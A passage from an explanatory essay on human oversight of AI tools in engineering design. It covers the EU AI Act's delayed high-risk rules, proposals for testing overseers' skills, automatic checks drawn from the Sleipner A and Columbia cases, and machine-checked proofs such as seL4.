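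Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. An AI tool that drafts structural calculations will have to follow these rules only if it falls into one of those categories.

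The delay is partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that providers and deployers already have a broader duty to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy". Authorities have been able to enforce this duty since August 2026.

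Some of the 2026 proposals would fill the gap in the Act. The World Economic Forum article proposes that the rules require overseers to demonstrate that they can override a system, not just be present. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor operators' rules, with a minimum amount of checking without AI, a regular test on cases with known answers, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs, not on a number of hours. Nobody has yet tested this scheme on people who oversee AI. Using it would at least produce the missing evidence, because organisations would regularly test the same people over time.

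Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often faster than anyone can follow. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are improving. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, but it also counts against their proposals, because breaks and training will not be enough if agents soon work too fast for anyone to follow.

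### Relying less on human checkers

An organisation can also reduce the number of errors that people have to catch. Physical tests are the most convincing way to do this, because they can reveal mistakes nobody thought to look for, but they are expensive and sometimes impossible. NASA explains that makers of commercial aircraft can reduce the risk of relying on simulations through many hours of test flights, whereas its spacecraft are often one of a kind, with few chances to fly again. It therefore depends on models more than most industries do. Most buildings are also one of a kind, though engineers can still test a joint or a section of wall.

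Automatic checks are much cheaper, and fatigue doesn't affect them. A short program could have compared the shear force with the water load on every wall of Sleipner A, including the ones nobody thought to check. NASA's standard also recommends designing a program's controls to prevent people from running it outside its limits. If Crater had worked that way, it would have blocked the damage calculation for such a large piece of foam, or at least required someone to override the limit. Mitchell and colleagues want machines to check whatever requires no judgment, so that people can concentrate on what does.

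Automatic checks are limited by the rules people write for them. A check that the forces balance will miss a forgotten snow load unless it takes the load from a source outside the model. If many firms use the same check, a mistake in it could let the same error into all their designs.

Machine-checked proofs offer more certainty than tests because a proof can cover every input within stated limits, while a test tries only some. A small, well-tested program checks each step of the proof. Writing such a proof by hand can take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

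If an AI system writes a proof, a proof checker would reject any faulty step, so there is much less need for a person who can spot errors in the proof. But someone still has to read the statement that the AI proved and decide whether it is the right one. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The program could still crash on larger inputs or calculate the wrong answer.

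Proofs could largely solve the problem of bugs in simulation tools. A proof that a finite element program solves its equations correctly would be the strongest possible form of code verification. Validation would still be needed, because no proof can show that the equations describe the actual building. Someone has to find out what the walls are made of, what loads they will carry and how people will use the building, and decide how much risk those people should have to accept.
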